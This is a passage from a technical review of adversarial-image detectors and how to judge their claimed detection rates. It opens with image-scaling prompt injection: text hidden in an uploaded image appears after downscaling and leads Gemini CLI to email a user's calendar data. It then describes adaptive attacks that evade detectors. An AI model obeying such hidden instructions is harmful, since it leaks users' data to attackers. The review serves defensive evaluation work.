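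In the most serious case, the security company attacked Gemini CLI, which lets people use Google's model from a command line. A user uploaded an ordinary-looking picture. When the system shrank it, an instruction appeared that made the model email the user's calendar data to the attacker. The model could do this without asking because a connected service was set to approve every action automatically.

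The method closely follows the original attack. Trail of Bits first sent test images, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, to work out how each product shrank pictures. It then chose a photograph with large dark areas and brightened the pixels that bicubic scaling weights most heavily. After shrinking, the dark background turned red and the hidden letters stayed black. This changes only part of the picture, so a score for the whole image could easily miss it. A patch score would be the natural choice, but the patch methods did worst on bicubic scaling.

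The attacker can also improve the image by trial and error. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) used an automated agent that adjusted the image according to the target model's replies. The agent's success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash was 84.5%, compared with 32.1% for attacks that didn't adapt.

In 2026, Zhao and colleagues studied a different kind of hidden instruction, using an image generator to build the shapes of letters into textured scenes such as foliage or woven cloth. At 512 by 512 pixels, the texture keeps a model from reading the words. Shrinking the image averages the texture away and leaves the letters. Because the attack doesn't depend on unread pixels, safer scaling doesn't stop it. In a test on 100 images, 68% of attacks succeeded without a defence, 67% with area scaling or a median filter, and 69% with JPEG compression followed by area scaling.

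Pixel comparison shouldn't help much here either. Shrinking and re-enlarging such a picture only blurs it, as it would any photograph of foliage, and there is no second picture for the detector to find.

However, the attack needs very heavy shrinking. Averaged over four commercial models, it succeeded on 58.8% of images when they were shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, but on 17.7% at 128, 6.9% at 224 and 5.6% at 336. It also had little effect on what the models did. When Zhao and colleagues placed the images on web pages, Gemini 3 Flash noticed the hidden text in 68% of trials, up from 37%, but took a harmful action in only 4.0%, up from 2.3%.

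ScaleGuard, a consistency detector, makes nine small copies of an image, using three sizes and three scaling methods, and has the model read the text in each copy and in the full-size picture. It rejects the image if words missing from the full-size picture appear consistently in the small copies. In the static test, it rejected 28 of 70 attack images. It rejected none of the 70 clean images, but with so few, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 4%. The model has to read ten images per upload, so the check takes far more computation than an MSE.

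Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads, where possible, instead of shrinking them. If a system must shrink an image, it should show the user the version that the model receives. Text inside an image should not trigger a sensitive action unless the user explicitly confirms that action.

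## Error rates against attackers who know the detector

An attacker who knows that a detector compares the predictions for an image and its processed copy can search for a perturbation that gives both the same wrong label. In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019), Yu, Hu and colleagues tested feature squeezing, one such detector, on ImageNet photographs at a false-positive rate of 10%. It caught 73.7% of attacks that were not designed to evade it but at most 0.2% of those that were, which is less than the 10% that random flagging would catch at the same false-positive rate.

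### What an adaptive test has to state

A report of an adaptive test has to state what the attacker knows about both the detector and the classifier, because "white-box" may refer only to the classifier. *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) assumes an attacker with full access to the classifier. Its detector counts label flips among ten random copies and combines them with other signals, with an average AUROC of 0.92. The AUROC was 0.87 on mixtures of attacks that were not in its training data, and 0.88 to 0.91 on attacks computed on other networks. All of these attacks are static because they target only a classifier, and the paper lists adaptive attacks among the remaining risks.

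Static and adaptive attacks must have the same perturbation budget, or the comparison mixes the effect of knowing the detector with the effect of a different budget. Budgets also differ widely between studies. Yu and colleagues allowed changes of 0.1, or about 26/255, which they say often causes visible distortion. Two studies from 2026 used 4/255.

An adaptive attack has two aims, a wrong label and a low detector score, and usually combines them in one quantity to maximise:

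classifier's error − λ × detector's score

The weight λ balances passing the detector against fooling the classifier. When λ is zero, the attack is static. When λ is very large, the search produces images that pass the detector easily but may keep their correct label. Nobody can tell in advance which weight is best for the attacker, so testers need to try a range and report the one with the highest joint success.

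The sign of the detector's score in the attacker's objective is easy to get wrong. Rojas (2025), in *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*, writes that the attacker minimises an objective that subtracts the detector's score. Minimising it would raise the score and make the attack easier to catch. The update rule printed below the formula increases the objective instead, so this is probably a slip in the text. The same mistake in code would make almost any detector look robust.

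Testers should also fix the threshold on clean images before the attack starts. They should use only images that the classifier already labels correctly, because otherwise its ordinary mistakes count as successful attacks.

Two checks can then reveal a weak attack. An attacker who knows the detector can always send the static images, so an adaptive attack should succeed at least as often as a static one. More search steps or a larger budget also shouldn't reduce the success rate.

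Even a careful test gives only a lower limit on what an attacker can achieve, since someone else may find a better attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences that leading machine-learning conferences had recently accepted. The designers had tested almost all of them against adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues still got past all thirteen using only well-known techniques. They shared the results with the designers, who acknowledged in twelve cases that the attacks worked.

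The original tests often reused an attack built for an earlier defence. Other tests maximised a quantity that didn't track success, so even a perfect search could have produced an image that failed as an attack. Tramèr and colleagues' own attacks were consistently simpler than the ones they replaced, but no single attack would have worked on every defence. They conclude that nobody can automate adaptive testing.

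### Why JPEG and randomness don't protect a detector by themselves

PGD calculates how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the result, and uses this to change the image. Rounding to 4 bits turns the values 120, 121 and 122 all into 119, so a tiny change has no effect and the calculated slope is zero. JPEG compression can cause the same problem because it also involves rounding. A zero slope doesn't show which way to change a pixel, so an attack that depends on exact slopes fails, and a tester can mistake this failure for robustness.

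But the attacker needs only an approximate slope. Over a wider range, the rounded value rises about as fast as the original, so the attacker can apply the real rounding and calculate the slope as if rounding left the image unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues note that this approximation often works against defences that clean up the image first. It is hard to design a detector that avoids this problem, because the detector needs a transformation that changes clean images very little, and the approximation improves as the transformation changes the image less.

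Attackers can also work without slopes, by trying changes to the input and watching the output. One of the thirteen defences destroyed the useful slopes by using a network in which tiny changes to the input cause large internal jumps, but it failed too.

Random transformations call for a different adjustment. If the detector rotates each image by a random angle, the attacker can't know the angle but can average over many possible ones:

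average score ≈ (1/n) × [score(r₁) + … + score(rₙ)]

Here each r is one random draw of the transformation. Lowering the average produces an image that passes the detector at most angles instead of just one, but takes about n times as much computation. Randomness therefore gives lasting protection only if no single perturbation works for most draws, and the draws can't differ much without the detector flagging clean images.

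### Joint success, and how AUROC misleads

The joint success rate, which is the share of attack images that are both mislabeled and missed by the detector, can't be calculated from the two separate rates alone. If an attack changes the label of 70% of images and the detector misses 85% of all the attack images, the joint success rate can be between 55% and 70%, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

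AUROC measures how well a detector separates attack images from clean ones, but it does not account for whether the attacks worked. It also averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would use.

Kalita and Singh (October 2026) show how misleading this can be. They adapted PGD to attack their consistency score, which is computed from six processed copies of the image. The attack took 20 steps, and its objective rewarded a wrong label and penalised differences in label or confidence between the copies and the current image. They ran it on four CIFAR-10 networks, approximating JPEG as described above. The attacker and defender drew their random noise separately.

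They report the share of labels changed and the AUROC, but not how often an attack both changes the label and evades the detector at a fixed false-positive rate. The last column is a rough estimate that assumes the scores for clean and attacked images follow bell curves of equal width.

| Budget | Weight λ | Labels changed | AUROC | Joint success at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 (static) | 98% | 0.81 | about 64–66% |
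| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 | about 55–70% |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 | 6% at most |
| 8/255 | 0 (static) | 100% | 0.76 | about 74% |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 | about 71–85% |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 | 9% at most |

AUROC exaggerates the harm done by the attack at weight 5. Its AUROC of 0.09 means that the attacked image looked more stable than the clean one in 91% of pairs. However, 94% of those attacked images had kept their label, so the attack had mostly made harmless images more stable. The static attack gets about ten times as many wrong labels past the detector, even though its AUROC is the best for the defender.

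Kalita and Singh conclude that, with this objective, an attacker can fool the classifier or keep the prediction stable, but rarely both. The results at weight 5 support this conclusion, but it looks too strong at weight 1, where a detector with an AUROC of 0.67 would catch only about 15% of attack images at a 5% false-positive rate, and most of the wrong labels would get through. They tried only a single objective with 20 steps and caution that stronger or differently weighted attacks may break the trade-off. They make no claim of robustness.

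The low success rate at weight 5 is doubtful evidence that stable wrong labels are scarce, because the stability term may have kept most searches from getting started. The attack starts from a correctly classified image, and until the label changes, the stability term favours changes that keep the copies on the correct label. A mildly processed copy responds to pixel changes much as the image itself does, so at weight 5 the pull back towards the correct label is probably several times stronger than the push away from it.

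Even a 6% success rate may be too high if the attacker can choose the image. An attacker who knows how the detector works can test images privately and send only one that works. If each image independently has a 6% chance of success, an attacker who tries 50 has a 95% chance of finding at least one.

### A near-total failure on ImageNet

Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, also from October 2026, report a much worse result for the defender. Their detector attaches to an existing classifier and combines three signals:

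- An energy score summarises all the logits, after subtracting each class's average.
- A fragility score compares the lead of the top class with how quickly that lead would shrink if the network's internal features changed.
- A consistency score compares the prediction for the image with the predictions for a mirrored copy and for a copy cropped to its central 90%.

The detector uses only clean images to put the three values on a common scale, then gives the most weight to whichever value is most unusual for the image being tested.

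Their adaptive attack was PGD with 40 steps and a budget of 4/255. It tried to raise the classifier's error and lower the combined score. Each aim suggests its own direction for changing the pixels, and the researchers scaled both directions to the same length before combining them. A weight of 0.5 therefore always gives the detector aim half as much influence as the label aim. They attacked 2,000 images on each of four ImageNet networks, with the threshold set to flag 5% of clean images. This is the joint success at each weight:

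| Network | λ = 0 (static) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% | 24.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% | 20.2% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% | 21.6% |

At the best weight for each network, the attack fooled the classifier on at least 99.7% of the images it had originally classified correctly. The detector missed 85% to 99% of these images, and almost all the ones it missed also fooled the classifier.

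The static column predicts the other columns poorly. Swin-T had the lowest joint success rate when the attacker ignored the detector, at 16.3%, but the highest when the attacker took it into account, at 99.3%.

The detector was also weak in some static tests. When Gursoy and Mansard pooled ten standard attacks, it caught only 6% to 13% of the images at the same false-positive rate. Some attacks may therefore evade the detector even if the attacker doesn't know about it. Gursoy and Mansard state that the detector is not robust to attackers who know it, and they limit their claims to static attacks.

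The same attack images also got past five simpler scores, including plain softmax confidence, at least 99% of the time, even though Gursoy and Mansard had not optimised the images against those scores. Using a score the attacker did not expect would not have helped in this case.

### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of weights. If Gursoy and Mansard had tried only 0, 2 and 4, their highest joint success would have been 31% to 77%, depending on the network, and the adaptive attack would have looked less effective than the static one on three of the four networks. They might reasonably have concluded that an attacker must give up most of the wrong labels to evade the detector. Kalita and Singh tried only 0, 1 and 5. The weights in the two studies are on different scales, so 0.25 in one does not correspond to 0.25 in the other, but a much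 better setting could easily lie between the values Kalita and Singh tested.

The search was also longer, at 40 steps instead of 20, and had more accurate gradients, because gradients can be computed directly through mirroring and cropping, whereas JPEG compression needs an approximation. Gursoy and Mansard did approximate one part of the fragility score, but before the attack they checked that their approximate detector gave the same scores on clean images as the real one.

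Error rates also depend on the images. A 224×224 ImageNet image has 49 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same limit per pixel gives the attacker far more ways to change it. ImageNet also has 1,000 classes instead of ten, many of them similar, which probably makes a stable wrong label easier to find.

Finally, a detector that uses six copies, including noisy, blurred and compressed ones, may be harder to fool than one that uses two copies and two other signals. Someone would have to run the ImageNet attack, with its full range of weights, on the consistency score to find out how much harder. Until then, the 6% is weak evidence that consistency checks resist informed attackers.

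### Re-tests of feature squeezing and MagNet

Xu and colleagues tested their own detector, feature squeezing, against an adaptive attacker on handwritten digits. To counter the attacker, they randomly varied the brightness cut-off for turning a pixel black or white. An attacker who prepared for three cut-offs still succeeded in 46.5% of untargeted attempts, and in 34.5% and 28.5% of attempts at two kinds of target class.

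The successful attacks visibly damaged the images. On average, the most heavily altered pixel changed by 89% to 96% of the full range, and many of the digits were unrecognisable or looked suspicious. However, digits are the most favourable case for this detector, because rounding to black and white removes most small changes and hardly affects the digits themselves.

Other researchers attacked the detector more successfully within two months of Xu and colleagues first posting their paper. In June 2017, *Adversarial Example Defenses* reported effective attacks on the combined detector, on the separate squeezing methods and on a defence built from several specialised classifiers. Images adapted to one defence often worked against others, so an attacker who prepared for the wrong detector may still succeed.

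*Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* found that stronger static attacks can be enough to evade feature squeezing on digits and CIFAR-10. Yu and colleagues also found this on ImageNet. At a false-positive rate of 10%, feature squeezing caught 33.6% of static attacks using Carlini and Wagner's loss with a perturbation budget of 0.03, but only 2% with a budget of 0.1. Unlike the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack, this version had a fixed budget and could use all of it to push the image much deeper into the wrong class.

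On CIFAR-10, the detector also missed nearly all of the attacks by Yu and colleagues that used full knowledge of it. At a false-positive rate of 10%, it caught 0.8% to 2.1% of them, compared with 89.2% of static attacks.

MagNet, the autoencoder-based detector, relied on a different kind of randomness. According to Rojas, Meng and Chen assumed that the defender would train many similar detectors from different random starting points and the attacker would not know which one was in use. This approach is weak because networks trained separately for the same task tend to make the same mistakes. Carlini and Wagner defeated MagNet later in 2017 with only slightly larger perturbations.

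Tian and colleagues still have the best result for randomness. Their randomly varied rotations caught 85% of informed attacks at the lowest confidence setting. Like Xu and colleagues, they tested on digits, where even a static attacker has the fewest options.

### Criteria that pull in opposite directions

Yu and colleagues tried to give the attacker two conflicting tasks. A clean photograph keeps its label under random noise, but it is close enough to a decision boundary that a deliberate attack can change its label in a few steps. An ordinary adversarial image changes label under random noise. The attacker can make it withstand noise by pushing it deeper into the wrong class, but this moves it away from the boundary, so a deliberate attack needs more steps to change its label than it needs for a clean photograph.

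The detector adds noise to the incoming image and measures the L1 distance between the predictions for the original and noisy versions. It also runs its own attack on the image and counts the steps needed to reach a randomly chosen class and the steps needed to leave the predicted one. It flags the image if any of the three numbers is too high.

The adaptive attack had a term for each test. Yu and colleagues weighted the wrong label heavily enough to get it almost every time, then varied the size of the search steps. For PGD on ImageNet, at a false-positive rate of 20%, the conflict shows clearly:

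| Step-size setting | Caught by the noise test alone | Caught by steps to a random class alone | Caught by the full detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

The attack had more trouble staying close to the boundary as it became more resistant to noise. Across the six ImageNet tests, the lowest detection rate was 49% at a false-positive rate of 20%, and 26.4% at 10%. Those rates would be too low for most uses, but they were far higher than the near-zero rates for feature squeezing in the same tests.

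The method did worse on CIFAR-10, where the lowest rates were 37.4% and 18.7%. Yu and colleagues explain that their CIFAR-10 network tolerated much less noise and that clean images that small lie relatively further from the boundary. They advise against using the detector where its two assumptions don't hold.

The improvement lasted only until the following year, when Tramèr and colleagues got past this detector and twelve other defences. They list it among the cases where a tester must check that increasing the quantity the attack maximises makes the attack more likely to succeed. The original attack also kept the weight on the wrong label fixed for each dataset, and Gursoy and Mansard's ImageNet results show how much can depend on that choice.

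The conflict held for that attack, but it was not guaranteed to hold for all attacks. Clean images pass both tests, so it is possible for an image to do so. Tramèr and colleagues found that many detectors fail against images whose internal features closely resemble those of a clean image from another class. Such an image can share whichever of the clean image's properties the detector checks.

Some detectors that don't use a processed copy have done slightly better in their designers' own tests. Rojas trained several small networks to imitate a larger one on clean images, and treated disagreement between them and the larger network as a sign of an adversarial image. Against an attacker with perfect knowledge, this detector stayed robust on two of four datasets. On the other two, it and the three detectors used for comparison all failed.

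### Making attacks more expensive

A detector adds more computing time for the defender than for the attacker, because the defender has to check every image, while the attacker only has to prepare the attacks. Defenders sometimes argue that a detector is still useful even if it can be evaded, because evasion takes more work.

If a service receives a million images, including 100 attacks, and computes the consistency score from six copies of each image, the defender runs the classifier six million extra times. A 20-step attack runs it seven times per step, so 100 attacks need 14,000 runs. Even if calculating the slopes triples the attacker's computation, the defender does more than 100 times as much. If the attacker also averaged over 30 random draws, the defender would do about five times as much.

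Checking the opposed criteria takes longer. The detector by Yu and colleagues needs about five seconds to check a clean ImageNet photograph, mostly because it repeatedly alters the image to push it out of its predicted class. At that rate, one machine would take about 58 days to check a million photographs.

Evading a detector can also make an attack more visible. Evading feature squeezing on digits required visible changes, and evading the frequency tests for image-scaling attacks reduced contrast. These effects help the defender little if no person looks at the image. But in the ImageNet attack on TriScore, the perturbation never exceeded 4/255, so the attack was no more visible than a static attack with the same perturbation limit.

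### Measured rates

The table gives the most successful adaptive attack on each detector at a stated budget and false-positive rate and, for comparison, the failed weight-5 attack. Yu and colleagues' attacks fooled the classifier almost every time, so their false-negative rates are close to the rates at which the attacks fooled both the classifier and the detector. The rates for their own detector were measured before it was defeated in 2020, so they are too favourable. The detectors cannot be strictly ranked because the budgets, datasets and attacks differ.

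| Detector | Images | Adaptive attack | Budget | False-positive rate | False-negative rate or joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing (Yu and colleagues) | ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner loss | 26/255 | 10% | 100% missed |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | PGD | 26/255 | 10% | 99.2% missed |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | PGD | 26/255 | 20% | 92.6% missed |
| Opposed criteria (Yu and colleagues) | ImageNet | PGD | 26/255 | 10% | 73.6% missed |
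| Opposed criteria | ImageNet | PGD | 26/255 | 20% | 51.0% missed |
| Opposed criteria | CIFAR-10 | PGD | 26/255 | 10% | 81.3% missed |
| Opposed criteria | CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner loss | 26/255 | 20% | 62.6% missed |
| Consistency score (Kalita and Singh) | CIFAR-10 | PGD, weight 1 | 4/255 | 5% | 55–70% joint success (rough estimate) |
| Consistency score | CIFAR-10 | PGD, weight 1 | 8/255 | 5% | 71–85% joint success (rough estimate) |
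| Consistency score | CIFAR-10 | PGD, weight 5 | 4/255 | Any | At most 6% joint success |
| TriScore on ViT-B/16 (Gursoy and Mansard) | ImageNet | PGD, weight 0.5 | 4/255 | 5% | 86.5% joint success |
| TriScore on ResNet-50 | ImageNet | PGD, weight 0.25 | 4/255 | 5% | 96.0% joint success |
| TriScore on RegNet | ImageNet | PGD, weight 0.25 | 4/255 | 5% | 97.2% joint success |
| TriScore on Swin-T | ImageNet | PGD, weight 0.5 | 4/255 | 5% | 99.3% joint success |

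## Checking a reported detection rate

A reported detection rate can be far too high even when every count behind it is correct. The rate depends on which images the researchers tested, how they chose the threshold and which attack images they counted. Most faults that inflate the rate leave signs in the paper.

### Missing false-positive rates

A paper that leaves out the false-positive rate may still give enough figures to calculate it. If the test used equal numbers of clean and attack images,

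false-positive rate = 1 + detection rate − 2 × accuracy

A detector with 95% accuracy that catches 99% of attacks therefore flags 9% of clean images. If the paper gives precision instead, the formula for equal numbers is

false-positive rate = detection rate × (1 − precision) / precision

With a detection rate of 95% and a precision of 90%, the result is 10.6%.

Unequal numbers of attack and clean images can make a useless detector look good. If a test has nine attack images for every clean one, a detector that flags everything has 90% accuracy and 90% precision. Its F1 score, a common way to average precision and detection rate, is 0.95.

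### Thresholds and attacks chosen with hindsight

The false-positive rate is measured on clean images, which don't depend on the attack, so a fixed threshold gives the same rate for every attack. If a table shows a different false-positive rate for each attack on the same clean images, the researchers changed the threshold between attacks, as Li and colleagues did with their sliding mask.

Researchers may try many versions of a detector on the test images and report only the best one, which is hard for readers to notice. Suppose 20 versions would each catch 80% of attacks in the long run, and the test has 100 attack images. If the versions make independent errors, the best of them will catch about 87 by luck. Researchers should state which images they used to choose the version and the threshold, and report results on different images.

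The choice of attack matters in the same way. Carlini and Wagner found that many of the ten detectors they tested in 2017 failed even against attackers who didn't know a detector existed, presumably because their designers had tested them only against other attacks. The test should therefore include at least one attack that wasn't used to develop the detector.

### Clean and attack images with different histories

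Researchers sometimes save their clean photographs as JPEG files but their attack images as PNG files, because JPEG compression could damage the perturbation. This is a particular problem when the detector uses JPEG to make its processed copy. An image just compressed as a JPEG changes little when the detector compresses it again at the same quality, and less than an image that wasn't. The detector could then separate the two groups even if the perturbation were zero.

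Some test programs pass attack images to the detector without saving them first, with decimal pixel values such as 120.37 that an ordinary 8-bit file can't hold. A trained detector may learn to recognise these decimals, and saving the image might have ruined the attack anyway.

To check for both problems, the researchers run clean images through the whole attack program with a perturbation budget of zero and save them exactly as they save the attack images. The detector should flag these images no more often than other clean images.

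### Failed attacks and easy photographs

Suppose researchers make 1,000 attack images, of which 400 fool the classifier. The detector flags 590 of the 600 failed attacks and 200 of the 400 successful ones. The paper could report a detection rate of 79%, although the detector misses half of the successful attacks. This can happen with a pixel score, which depends on the size of a change whether or not it fools the classifier. With prediction scores, failed attacks are usually harder to detect, so including them lowers the rate, unless the paper counts every failed attack as a success for the defence. A warning sign is a test with exactly 1,000 clean and 1,000 attack images and no figure for how many attacks worked.

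The choice of clean images can also hide false alarms. It is reasonable to attack only images that the classifier labels correctly, but measuring false positives only on those images can understate the rate. If a classifier is 75% accurate, and the detector flags 2% of the clean images it gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong, the false-positive rate across all clean images is 6.5%, not 2%. Testing only on photographs of a single quality causes a similar error, as Kim, Kim and Woo discovered when their detector flagged most of the heavily compressed images in a competition.

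### A 100% detection rate in face verification

The January 2026 study *Diffusion-Driven Deceptive Patches* reports that an SSIM cut-off of 0.98 detected adversarial patches in all 500 face images tested. The scores ranged from 0.935 to 0.958, with a median of 0.947. The text says all 500 scores were above the cut-off, but they were all below it, so the rule must be to flag scores below 0.98.

SSIM here compares each original photograph with its patched version. The proposed system's other signals, such as image hashes, outlines of changed areas and differences in colour, use the same pair.

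The results include no scores for clean images. An unaltered photograph compared with itself has an SSIM of exactly 1, so any cut-off between 0.958 and 1 would have given 100% detection with no false alarms. Checking whether the two files were identical would have worked equally well. A more useful test would have included harmless changes, such as compression, cropping or a brightness adjustment, to see whether they also lower SSIM below 0.98.

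A face-verification system in use receives the patched picture without the original. It stores a photograph of each registered person, but taken in a different pose and lighting. The SSIM between that photograph and a new picture would normally be far below 0.98, so the rule would reject nearly every honest user. Using a processed copy of the new picture as the reference would require a new cut-off, because clean photographs in the original Decamouflage test had an average SSIM of only 0.91 after shrinking and re-enlarging.

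Even with the original available, the 100% detection rate doesn't hold for all the patches in the study. A separate experiment covers ten combinations of image group and patch position. The patch succeeded in nine, but four of those had an SSIM above 0.98, so the detector would not have flagged them. The study also reports an overall attack success rate of 81%, but doesn't separate successful from failed patches among the 500 images.

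### Turning a detector into a classifier

Some claims show none of these faults and are still implausible. Tramèr (2021) provides a way to check them in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. He proved that anyone with a detector robust to perturbations of size ε can build a classifier robust to perturbations of size ε/2, although the classifier would be extremely slow.

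The proof treats the classifier and its detector as one system that responds to each image with either a label or an alarm. The system is robust on a clean image x if it meets two conditions. It must label x correctly, which rules out a system that raises an alarm on every image. For every altered image within distance ε of x, it must either raise an alarm or give the correct label.

The new classifier handles an incoming image z as follows:

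1. It runs the system on z. If there is no alarm, it uses the system's label.
2. If there is an alarm, it searches all the images within distance ε/2 of z for one that raises no alarm, and uses the label of that image.
3. If no such image exists, it picks a label at random.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker has turned x into z with a change of at most ε/2. The system is robust up to distance ε from x, so any image within that distance that raises no alarm has the correct label. If z raises no alarm, its label is therefore correct. If z does raise an alarm, the search is certain to find an image that doesn't, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and raises no alarm. The search may find a different image first, but that image is at most ε/2 from z and therefore at most ε from x, so its label is also correct.

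With ε = 8/255, for example, the attacker can raise a pixel value from 120 to 124. The search can raise it another four levels, to 128, still within eight levels of the original. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The search makes the classifier so slow. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and if each can change by up to four levels in either direction, the search must consider 9³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 2,900 digits. Smarter searches would skip most of them, but Tramèr knows of no efficient way to do this for a neural network.

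He also proved the reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector that is robust at ε, by raising an alarm whenever any image within ε/2 of the input has a different label. Suppose an attack image at distance ε passed this test with a wrong label. Every image within ε/2 of it would then have that wrong label, including the one halfway to the clean image. But the halfway image is also within ε/2 of the clean image, where the classifier is always right, so no such attack image can exist. If computing time is ignored, allowing a system to raise an alarm therefore exactly doubles the perturbation size it can withstand.

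Results for certified defences closely match this. These defences come with a proof that no attack within the budget can succeed. One classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a detector fast enough to use in practice had 37% at 8/255.

### Comparing a claim with the best classifiers

To use the theorem as a check, a reader needs the detector's robust accuracy, the share of images on which it meets both conditions. Few papers report this, but a lower limit follows from three more common figures:

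robust accuracy ≥ 100% − classifier's error on clean images − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

The true value may be higher, because the same image can count in more than one of the three terms.

One of Tramèr's examples is a CIFAR-10 detector that Raghuram and colleagues published in 2021. At an L2 budget of 4, they reported a classifier error of 5%, a false-positive rate of at most 20% and a false-negative rate of at most 19%, even against adaptive attacks. These figures imply a robust accuracy of at least 56%, and therefore that a slow classifier could reach the same robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%. The same detector's test on handwritten digits allowed changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. The attacks in that test must have been weak, because an attacker with that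 budget could often replace one digit with another.

Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier better than the best then available. Three of the 12 have already come up in earlier sections. All three claims are for ImageNet:

| Detector | Claimed budget | Implied robust accuracy | Classifier used for comparison, at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
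| Hendrycks and Gimpel | 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| Feature squeezing | L2 of 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Opposed criteria (Yu and colleagues) | 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

Most of the 14 papers had tested only static attacks. Tramèr treated those results as estimates of the worst case, as readers often do. If a paper explicitly limits its claim to static attacks, the claim doesn't imply a better classifier, but the detection rate isn't evidence of robustness either.

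The comparison figures have risen since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the leading results as of July 2026 on RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers trained to resist attacks. CIFAR-100 is a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

| Images | Detector's claimed budget | Half the budget | Best robust accuracy of a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 8/255 | 75.28% |
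| CIFAR-10 | L2 of 1.0 | L2 of 0.5 | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 16/255 | 8/255 | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 8/255 | 4/255 | 62.12% |

Suppose a paper reports a new CIFAR-10 detector that misses only 3% of attacks at a budget of 16/255, with a false-positive rate of 5% and a classifier error of 5%. Its robust accuracy would be at least 87%, well above 75.28%, so the claim needs much stronger evidence than an ordinary attack test. The check is less sensitive on ImageNet because classifiers make more errors on clean images. With a classifier error of 25% and miss and false-positive rates of 5% each, robust accuracy would be at least 65%, only slightly above 62.12%.

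Many CIFAR-10 papers use a budget of 8/255, and the comparison then requires a classifier's robust accuracy at 4/255. RobustBench doesn't rank CIFAR-10 classifiers at 4/255. Its leading model's robust accuracy at that budget must lie between 75.28%, its robust accuracy at 8/255, and 93.6%, its accuracy on clean images. A more exact figure requires attacking several leading models at 4/255, because the best model at one budget may not be the best at another. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found that all ten ImageNet models they compared moved at least two places in the ranking when the budget changed.

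*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that the comparison figures are only upper limits. A claim that exceeds them is therefore even less plausible than it looks.

The check works only with rates at a fixed threshold, so an AUROC is not enough. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested their detector with four attacks designed to take it into account, which is a better test than most papers report. But their main result is an AUROC averaged over 540 combinations of those attacks, three datasets, three changes of classifier, five amounts of training data and three repetitions. That average could hide an attack that nearly always succeeds, so a buyer would need the error rates for each attack.

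### Limits of the comparison

A detection claim may be true even if it implies a classifier more robust than the best known one. The theorem shows only that a slow classifier with that robustness would exist, and the detector's designers may have made a breakthrough. Robust classification is possible in principle, since people do it. The claim is still doubtful because the slow classifier would need no more training data than the detector, and researchers know of no way to gain that much robustness just by using more computing time on each image. If someone found one, the comparison would be much weaker evidence against the claim.

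Passing the check doesn't prove much either. Yu and colleagues claimed a detection rate only two percentage points above the comparison figure, and a stronger attack still defeated their detector the following year.

The theorem also requires a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that two changes made together can't cover more distance than the sum of the two made separately. Patch size doesn't obey it, because a single patch covering two small patches in opposite corners would fill almost the whole image. The theorem doesn't cover image-scaling attacks either, because the attacker has no fixed limit on distance. For these attacks, the only check is a new test on different images, such as the one that exposed the weak scores in Decamouflage.

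### What a credible report must contain

These are the minimum contents, in the order in which to check them:

1. **The comparison.** The report names the two images or predictions that the detector compares, and the system will have both in use.
2. **The clean images.** The report gives their number and source. They include images that the classifier gets wrong and images of varying quality, and they went through the same resizing and saving as the attack images.
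3. **The threshold.** The researchers fixed a single threshold using separate images, before the test.
4. **Both error rates at that threshold.** The report gives the false-positive and false-negative rates with the counts behind them, and the classifier's accuracy on clean images.
5. **The attacks.** The report gives each attack's budget and settings and the share of images that fooled the classifier. At least one attack played no part in building the detector.
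6. **An adaptive test.** The report gives the joint success of an attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector, with the same threshold and budget.
7. **A comparison with robust classifiers.** If the claim exceeds the best robust accuracy at half the budget, the report acknowledges this and explains how it could be true.
8. **The expected alarms.** For a product, the seller estimates how many alarms the buyer will get per day and how many will be real, since nearly all of them may be false when attacks are rare.
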